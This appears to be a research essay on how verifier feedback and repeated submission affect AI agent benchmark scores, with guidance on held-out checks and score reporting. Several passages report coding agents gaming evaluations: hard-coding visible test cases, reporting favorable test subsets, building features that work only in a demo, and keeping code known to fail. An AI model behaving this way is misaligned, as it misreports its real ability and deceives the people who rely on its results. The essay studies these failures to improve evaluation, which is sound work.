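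Feedback can raise the risk above that of the independent case. An agent told that E failed will work on the sum, and many wrong answers can produce the correct sum. Its later wrong answers are therefore more likely to pass than its first one was. The 22.6% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for a real run.

### Thirty regular expressions and 24 test strings

A regular expression is a pattern that accepts some strings of characters and rejects all others. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write one for each of 30 descriptions. The verifier compared each answer with a reference expression on 24 strings, 12 to accept and 12 to reject. After a failure, the agent saw up to four strings that its expression had misclassified, and whether each should have been accepted or rejected.

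The agent solved 5 of the 30 tasks at the first attempt and all 30 by the sixth. In a separate comparison with four attempts, it solved 27 tasks with these counterexamples, 7 when it learned only how many tests had failed, and 8 when asked in general terms to correct itself. The counterexamples evidently helped a great deal. The agent didn't simply memorize the test set, since a typical run revealed at most about seven of the 24 strings.

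Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for new strings on which each accepted expression disagreed with the reference. They tried up to 320 strings at a time, concentrating on likely boundary cases. If they found disagreements, they showed the agent up to four and let it make one repair. They did this up to twice per task. At the end, 23 of the 30 expressions (76.7%) had no known disagreement.

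That figure includes the extra repairs, so it overstates how many expressions were right when they first passed. The search added 80 counterexamples, at most eight per task, so at least ten expressions must have disagreed with the reference when they first passed, and at most 20 of the 30 were right.

Disagreeing with the reference isn't always a mistake, though. One description asks for strings that contain "dog", or else a character or a numeral. The agent's first accepted expression allowed any string containing "dog". After the extra tests, the revised expression allowed the word "dog" only on its own, so it would reject "hot dog stand", which is hard to reconcile with the description. Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of vague instructions, and the agent may have learned the quirks of the reference from some of the repairs.

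### Feedback from a tool that raises false alarms

A verifier's mistakes can also mislead the agent directly. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, whether a stated property always holds in each of 32 Java programs. The model could leave a case unresolved. In one condition, it also saw the raw output of JBMC, a tool that searches a program's possible executions for a violation.

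| | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Model with raw JBMC output | 22.0 | 7 | 3.0 |
| JBMC with validation, no model | 26 | 0 | 6 |

The model's rows are averages over three runs. With the tool's output, the model left 15.3 fewer cases unresolved and gave 9.3 more correct verdicts and 6 more wrong ones. The share of its verdicts that were wrong rose from 7% to 24%. A score that counts only correct verdicts improves greatly, but the feedback made the model less useful if one wrong verdict does more harm than about one and a half correct ones do good. That may well be true in software assurance, where a wrong verdict can clear a real defect.

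JBMC's raw output contains false alarms. On a larger set of 111 tasks that included these 32, Al Mamun and colleagues could not reproduce 12 of its reported violations by running the program. The rule in the last row discards such reports, along with violations of properties other than the one in question. The model did not receive the results of this validation, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have misjudged validated evidence. The model also gave a single verdict per run and did not revise it. Even so, the experiment's results are a reason to validate a tool's reports before an agent acts on them.

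### Fitting the tests that the feedback reveals

An agent that sees a failed test can fix its program or add an exception for that test. If the test calls a function with the list [1, 2] and expects 3, the agent can add a line that returns 3 only for that list and leave the fault in place.

The coding feedback in Seq@K shows a model two failed tests per message, which makes it possible to pass every test without solving the task. Yen and colleagues ended each message with an instruction to fix the general logic and not to hard-code the cases, but the same tests decided whether the next attempt passed. A model can see up to eight tests within five attempts, so if its program fails no more than eight, it could in principle pass by hard-coding those cases.

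Yen and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback shows the model part of what they grade, and that the score measures success with that information. An agent that could have cheated to pass didn't necessarily do so. Sonnet 4.6's renamed function, for example, was an ordinary correction. An evaluator could find out whether an agent cheated by running the final programs and the reference solutions on new inputs.

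In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build or improve other agents, the coding agents often fitted their work to the visible cases. They did so in 14 of 25 runs that required optimizing an existing agent, and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered a result. One result from DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on held-out ones. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models used keywords to recognize visible task categories and applied a prepared set of instructions to each. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases, but both fell by about 15 points on the held-out ones.

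A program can also fail new tests without having been fitted to the old ones. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran model-written tests on code changes produced independently of them. Of the 229 changes that passed, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to software in stages, the hidden tests passed in only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing. The rate was only slightly higher, at 54.9%, when the checks covered every stated criterion. To show that feedback caused overfitting, an evaluator therefore has to compare the gap between visible and held-out results with the same gap in runs without feedback.

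### Held-out checks

A held-out check tests the final answer without ever showing the agent the results. In Accelerate Bench, agents practice on a public test, but a private verifier sets the score. Liu and colleagues hide the checking code and some of the inputs from the agent. For an airflow simulation, the hidden inputs include other speeds and wing angles.

A hidden verifier can still be incomplete, so Liu and colleagues tested theirs on six valid and eight invalid programs prepared for the purpose. It accepted all the valid ones and rejected all the invalid ones, including four that had passed tests of a single component and failed only when the whole application ran. This is good evidence that the verifier works on the two tasks they tested, but the benchmark has 32 tasks. Most private sets also contain the public inputs, so part of the score comes from cases that the agent practiced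 on. Reporting scores on the new inputs separately would give a cleaner measure.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot without this separation, in which agents tried to improve published scientific models and had access to the original code and test data. In 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation severely, for example by reporting only a favorable part of the test set or hard-coding outputs. For the main experiment, the researchers removed the test data from the agents' environment and had a separate agent do the scoring. Auditing models that had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot flagged no run in the main experiment. That experiment also had cleaner code and clearer metrics, so holding out the test data may not be the only reason for the improvement.

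New inputs don't help when a requirement has no test. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), two coding agents had to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library for another web framework. The 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, agents could call the tests during development and see which passed.

The agents used the tests in 11 of those runs and scored 221 or 222 every time. Without access to the tests, they scored between 148 and 189. But in 7 of the 11 runs, at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only in the demo. The library either lacked the function or contained a version that the demo never called. The agents without access delivered real but incomplete libraries.

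Every test fairly checked the table's behavior, and more tests through the same demo would probably have passed too. Ma and colleagues exposed the problem by disabling library code. In one run that had scored 222, they replaced the library's column-resizing code with an empty function, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another run with the same score, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail, as it should. The study covered only two agents and 18 runs, so it can't show how common this is, but it shows that a held-out check has to cover what the feedback left out.

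### Do the lessons carry over to new tasks?

An agent's answer can pass every held-out check even if the agent has learned nothing it can use on the next task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write down lessons after each failure and consult them later. The lessons went into a memory, a skill document or the harness's instructions, while the model itself stayed the same. In the main experiment, agents retried tasks they had already failed three times, without receiving verdicts from the grader.

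The lessons helped agents solve some of the tasks they came from. On four test websites, agents succeeded in 3.5 to 15.4% of these retries, depending on the model and site. On unseen tasks from the same sites, most combinations ended at or below their starting score. In one of the larger drops, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, but there were only 27 test tasks, so this was a drop from seven solved tasks to two. Some scores did improve. With one of the methods, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21.6% to 32.2% on unseen shopping tasks.

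Zhao and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B the grader's feedback. For household tasks, the feedback listed which goal conditions the agent had met. For customer-service tasks, it could include the exact action the grader checked for, including details such as the customer's new address. Lessons written with this feedback led to better results on unseen tasks than lessons written without it, but the gains were limited. Lessons from successful runs helped considerably more than either.

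One likely reason is that the feedback describes what went wrong in a particular case. For example, a customer's address may be all the agent needs to repair one order, but it won't help with the next. A successful run, by contrast, shows a whole procedure that the agent can reuse. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the successful runs came from tasks the agent had already solved three times, and the failed runs came from tasks it had never solved.

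### A grader that changed what it graded

Repeated submission also makes it important that the verifier not change the agent's work. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by changing records in a database. To decide whether an agent succeeded, the verifier records the state of the database, resets it, carries out the reference solution and compares the two results. Afterwards, the database contains the reference solution's changes instead of the agent's.

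The first verdict, which the benchmark's own software uses, is unaffected because the grader has recorded the agent's result before the reset. Chen's harness graded each run again after the session had ended. This second check graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

The harness recorded a success rate of 94.3% across 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. Because of the fault, the harness had counted 1,244 failures as successes, but no successes as failures. The fault also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, 98.0%, but fell to third of four after the correction, with 64.4%. Qwen3.7-Plus rose from second to first, with 73.1%, although its lead over the new runner-up was too small to be reliable.

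The same fault could do even more damage in a harness that returns feedback, because such a harness has to grade every submission. If the first submission failed and the grader left the reference solution behind, the agent could resubmit without changing anything and pass the database check. In a comparison with a receipt arm, this would look like a gain from feedback if the harness graded the receipt arm only at the end, or a gain from retrying if it graded both arms after every submission.

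The safest protection is to grade a copy of the agent's work, as PerfRace and Zero2Repo do. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator can compare the environment before and after grading, and check that an agent that does nothing still fails on its second submission. Comparing only the verdicts from two calls may not be enough. When Chen put faults into graders, such a comparison detected none of 57 faulty cases, while a fuller set of checks that also examined the state detected 54.

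## Whether the score measures reasoning or use of the verifier

People can misread a score even when the verifier works as intended. Suppose the shop's agent passes all five criteria on its third submission, after two messages about what was wrong. This result shows that the agent delivered a correct report within three submissions, but not that it can prepare next month's report, when nobody will send it any messages.

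*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual habit of treating a good result on a set of mathematics problems as equivalent to mathematical ability.

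Two kinds of validity matter most here. *Ecological validity* is how closely a test resembles the setting where people will use the system, so it depends on whether the agent would get similar feedback there. *Predictive validity* is how well the score predicts later performance, such as success on a new task without feedback.

Resubmission can also improve validity. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to measure only the intended ability. They found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which can be a challenge in itself, and they recommend allowing retries to separate formatting skill from skill at the task. If the shop's agent resubmits after learning that its file was unreadable, the score becomes a better measure of its bookkeeping. But the score also depends on how well the agent uses feedback if it is told that E failed and then resubmits.

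### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about final scores can argue as follows:

1. The final answer depends on information that only the grader had.
2. An agent in use will lack that information.
3. Therefore, the final score overstates what the agent can do alone.

The final answer depends on the grader more in some tasks than in others. The best evidence that it depends on the grader is that agents repaired about twice as many criteria when the critic had read the rubric, while critics without the rubric didn't help on average. The best evidence against this is that in the AI Security Institute's study, agents made most of their gains without any feedback on four of five benchmarks.

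If the grader reveals a requirement that the task never stated, failing to meet it on the first submission doesn't reflect the agent's reasoning. The first score is then too low as a measure of reasoning, and the final score may be more accurate.

If the task states a requirement and the agent violates it, the agent could have found the error by checking its work, but the verifier found it instead. The sceptic has a strong case here because finding the error was part of the problem. An evaluator can often tell whether the task stated a requirement by looking for the sentence that supports each failed criterion.

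Even if both premises hold, the difference between the final and first scores doesn't measure the overstatement. An agent that expects feedback may submit early and leave the checking to the verifier, so its first score may understate what it can do alone.

### Who supplies feedback in use?

Some developers already run agents in a loop much like the one in these evaluations, so the claim that agents in use lack feedback is too general. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* documents a beta component that lets a developer attach a rubric to a request. A rubric for a haiku might require three lines, a five-seven-five syllable pattern and a spring theme. When the agent finishes, a second model checks each criterion and describes what is missing for any that failed. The agent then revises until every criterion passes or the grader has run three times, the default limit.

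The grader in this loop has less information than most benchmark graders. It has the user's rubric, the transcript, and any tools the developer provides for running tests or reading files, but no reference answer. When a benchmark's checklist comes from a reference answer, its feedback can therefore help the agent in ways that this loop's feedback can't. The documentation shows only that developers can build such loops, not how many use them or how much the results improve.

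*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested expert feedback on 322 jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The jobs include translation, data analysis and engineering, and the researchers favored simple, well-defined ones. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical or important. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical or important criterion. When an agent failed, a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and added comments, and the agent could try again.

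| | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

About one failed job in five succeeded after expert feedback. The figures in the middle column slightly underestimate what one round can achieve, because some failed jobs never got a second attempt. If those had succeeded at the same rate as the others, the figures would be about one to three points higher. But Yi and colleagues had no group of agents that tried again without feedback, so some of the jobs that succeeded after feedback might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

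The first column may also overstate unaided performance. In the published procedure, the agent receives the rubric with the job, before its first attempt. If the experiments followed that procedure, the agents began with a list of requirements that an ordinary client wouldn't have written. In that case, they would mostly have learned from the feedback which of those requirements they had missed.

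UpBench is good evidence that people can give feedback on individual criteria for ordinary paid work. It is weaker evidence that they usually will, because the researchers hired the reviewers and gave them a rubric. A client may simply write that the spreadsheet looks wrong. Reviewing also costs money, and Yi and colleagues calculate when it is worth paying for. If an approach succeeds with probability $s$ and costs $c$, its expected net value on a job worth $V$ is $sV-c$. Human feedback therefore pays off when

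$$V>\frac{c_H-c_L}{s_H-s_L},$$

where $H$ stands for the agent with feedback and $L$ for the agent alone. Feedback raised Claude's completion rate by 11.5 points. If it added 10 dollars to the average cost of a job, it would be worthwhile for jobs worth more than about 87 dollars.

Whether an evaluation's feedback is realistic therefore depends on who would supply it in use. The answer differs considerably between the following four cases.

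When an agent works on a program with tests, the developer's test suite supplies the feedback, and the agent can run it any number of times. This is realistic for checking that a change hasn't broken existing features. It is less realistic for a new feature if the benchmark's tests were written alongside the human solution, because a developer requesting the feature wouldn't have those tests yet. An evaluator could give agents the old tests during the run and keep the new ones for the final score.

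When the task is to write a formal proof, a proof checker supplies the feedback, and anyone with the formal statement can run the same checker. The agent in the evaluation has no advantage over an agent working for a user, provided both get the same number of tries and the same amount of computation. The final score then fairly measures whether a user would end up with a proof. The remaining question is who translates the problem into a formal statement and checks that it expresses what the user meant.

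In some cyber tasks, the attacker can tell without a grader that an attack worked, for example by gaining access to a server. The final score is therefore relevant to the risk. But a real defender may notice the tenth attempt and block the eleventh, whereas a test environment without defenders lets the agent continue. The feedback in the test also has to match what an attacker would see. An attacker can see that a login worked, but would not get a note explaining which step of the attack was wrong.

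**Medical advice.** Patients don't have a score like the one agents received on HealthBench, and usually nobody can supply such feedback when it is needed. A patient may find out later that the advice was wrong, but by then it may have done harm, and a recovery doesn't prove that the advice was right. A doctor could review the answer and ask for changes. It is reasonable to test a doctor and an agent working together, but the result wouldn't show that patients can rely on the agent alone.

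McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction between tasks with an outside verifier and open-ended expert reasoning, but the medical case shows that this distinction doesn't depend only on the subject. A hospital where a specialist checks every answer can provide feedback that a patient at home can't.

### Replies in defense of the final score

Yen and colleagues describe the loop of proposal, feedback and revision as the dominant way people use agents, in coding and far beyond it. They reject the assumption that working alone is the ability that matters. If they are right, a test that never allows a revision omits much of what agents are used for. An agent that ignores a clear objection is a poor assistant even if its first drafts are good.

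This is a strong reason not to discard final scores altogether, but it supports a narrower claim than the scores might suggest. Success with detailed feedback doesn't show that an agent can use vague feedback. The score within K attempts also includes tasks the agent solved on the first attempt, so an agent can score well without being good at revision. An agent that guesses until something passes gets the same credit as one that understood the feedback.

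*GameAtlas* reports scores for both the first submission and the final delivery, which capture different aspects of performance. A single run produces both scores, so reporting them takes almost no extra work. Readers with different needs can then choose different models, as they might here, because the model that led at first submission did not lead at final delivery.

The two scores don't fully separate working alone from using feedback, because the gain between them includes work the agent did locally. However, the gain leaves out local work if an agent never uses a submission and only hands in its work at the end. GameAtlas then uses the final delivery for both scores, so the gain is zero even if the agent revised its work ten times on its own.

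People who evaluate the safety of AI systems may want the final score for a different reason, to learn whether someone with money, time and expertise could produce a dangerous result. McFadyen and colleagues point out that performance at large budgets is informative about well-resourced actors, and performance at small budgets about people with fewer resources. When the concern is a well-resourced actor, the final score is useful even though the agent had help, because a determined attacker would help it too and a low unaided score could be falsely reassuring.

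However, that argument holds only if an attacker could plausibly get similar feedback. If only the evaluator has the answer key, the final score may be one that no attacker could reach. The score could also understate what an attacker could achieve, since an expert who explains each mistake may get more out of an agent than a verifier that returns only pass or fail. A safety evaluation is more useful if it reports the unaided score too and specifies what kind of helper the assisted score represents.

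### Two designs that keep the answer key out of the loop

In the embedded-software benchmark's main condition, the agent works unaided. The hardest of the benchmark's five tasks is to write the software for a filter tank. The software must count three clear readings, let the water settle for at least 400 milliseconds and then open the drain. If the water becomes cloudy again during settling or draining, the software must start over.

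The agent relies on its own tests and simulations until it submits the program to the hidden evaluator. García-Carrasco and colleagues also required every hidden check to correspond to something in the written description, so a failed check shouldn't depend on an unstated requirement. This removes one of the two situations that the sceptic's first premise covers.

Three other conditions served as comparisons. In one, the agent had a single submission and no tools for testing its work. In the other two, it could resubmit within an hour. In one of these, it received only a pass or fail, and in the other, a detailed account of the failure. For each model and condition, the table shows how many of 15 runs passed.

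| | No test tools, one submission | Own checks, one submission | Pass or fail, repeated submission | Detailed feedback, repeated submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

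The choice of score hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which passed nearly everything in every condition. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 27% of runs with its own checks and 67% with detailed feedback. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that this model can often repair a fault once the evaluator points to it but is much weaker at building its own checks. They warn that reporting only the detailed-feedback condition would overstate how well agents work autonomously.

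The tools for building and testing added only two passes in 105 runs, and GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with them. These totals suggest that agents are generally weak at checking their own work, perhaps because their tests reflected the same misunderstandings as the work itself.

The rise from 39 to 48 combines the effects of feedback and retrying, because agents that received a pass or fail could also submit more than once. The rise from 48 to 56 better isolates the effect of the message's content, since both groups could resubmit and only the message differed. All of that net gain came from the Qwen models, while each GPT model passed one fewer run.

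With 15 runs per cell, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 to 50 percentage points or more, and even the 40-point rise for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is smaller than that. The main condition allowed one submission, yet Qwen3.5-4B averaged 12.7 hidden evaluations per run, which is hard to reconcile with the limit. The agents didn't receive the evaluator's details, but a clean test of unaided work would need to rule out repeated evaluation.

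In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate checking system, rather than the benchmark's grader, gives the agent feedback while it works. The agent registers claims about its work, and language models in the checking system turn each claim into checks, run them and review the evidence. If a check refutes a claim, the agent receives the counterexample with its next call.

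When the agent says it has finished, the system checks the result against a list of requirements. One of the models wrote this list from the task description and basic information about the initial workspace, without seeing the agent's solution. This prevents the agent from replacing the task with an easier one, such as passing only the tests it was given. No model can award a pass directly. A fixed program combines the evidence, and a check that crashes doesn't count in the agent's favor.

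The benchmark's own criterion still determines the score. Sun and colleagues ran the same agent, based on GPT-5.6-luna, on three sets of tasks with and without the checking system. In CyberGym, the agent has to find an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not its patched version.

| | Tasks | Solved without checking system | Solved with it | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
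| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, both agents first arrived at the same wrong number. It differed from the right one by less than a trillionth, so a numerical calculation couldn't distinguish the two numbers. The checking system showed by analysis, without using the answer key, that the answer was wrong, and the agent that received this feedback corrected it.

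Each agent ran only once per task, so the results for individual benchmarks are uncertain. But across all three benchmarks, the agent with the checking system did better on 30 of the 39 tasks where the two agents differed. If the system had no effect, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur only about once in a thousand experiments.

It is less clear that the checks caused the whole improvement. Runs with the checking system took about ten times as long, and no ordinary agent got the same extra time for comparison. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the system also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without approval, which might help even if the agent learned nothing about its errors. On CyberGym, the agent improved without this, so being sent back can't explain every gain, but the extra time might.

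The sceptic's premises mostly don't apply to this design, because the feedback doesn't depend on information that only the grader had, and a user could run the same checking system. The result still describes the agent combined with a slow and expensive checker rather than the agent alone, which is fair to the product if the user will have both.

Independent checking can also expose mistakes in the official score. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and a matching eigenvector. One submitted program received full marks, but the checking system tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program returned an eigenvector that failed the condition stated in the task. The official tests checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and the speed test didn't check the answers.

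Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the case is ambiguous. The matrix combined numbers around $10^{23}$ with numbers below 1, and ordinary random matrices caused no failure, so the failure looks partly like a rounding bug. But the agent kept the faulty code after its own stress test had shown a similar failure.

The checking system makes mistakes too. In a separate experiment, it had to choose the best of five recorded runs for each task. On two tasks it approved work that failed the official tests, and on two others it read part of the task too literally and rejected the only run that passed. Feedback that doesn't come from the answer key can therefore lead an agent away from a correct solution, and evaluators can detect this only if they keep the official score separate from the feedback.

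### Which score supports which claim

The two designs support different claims, so an evaluator should decide which claim to make before choosing the score. Neither design replaces a test of how well an agent repairs its mistakes.

| Claim | Score to report | Controls it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solves the task unaided. | The answer it hands in when it decides it has finished | The agent knows that it has one submission and gets no feedback from the verifier. The task states every requirement. The report says which tools and tests the agent could use. |
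| The agent repairs its work when told what is wrong. | The share of failed criteria it repairs, compared with the share it repairs after a receipt | Both groups start from the same flawed answers and have equal tries and computation. The evaluator counts regressions and checks that the messages don't reveal the answer. |
| The agent can be brought to a solution. | The share of tasks solved within a stated number of submissions, or the quality of the final delivery | The report says what the feedback contains, who would supply it in use and what it costs. A held-out check tests the final answer, and a run without feedback shows how much help the agent needed. |
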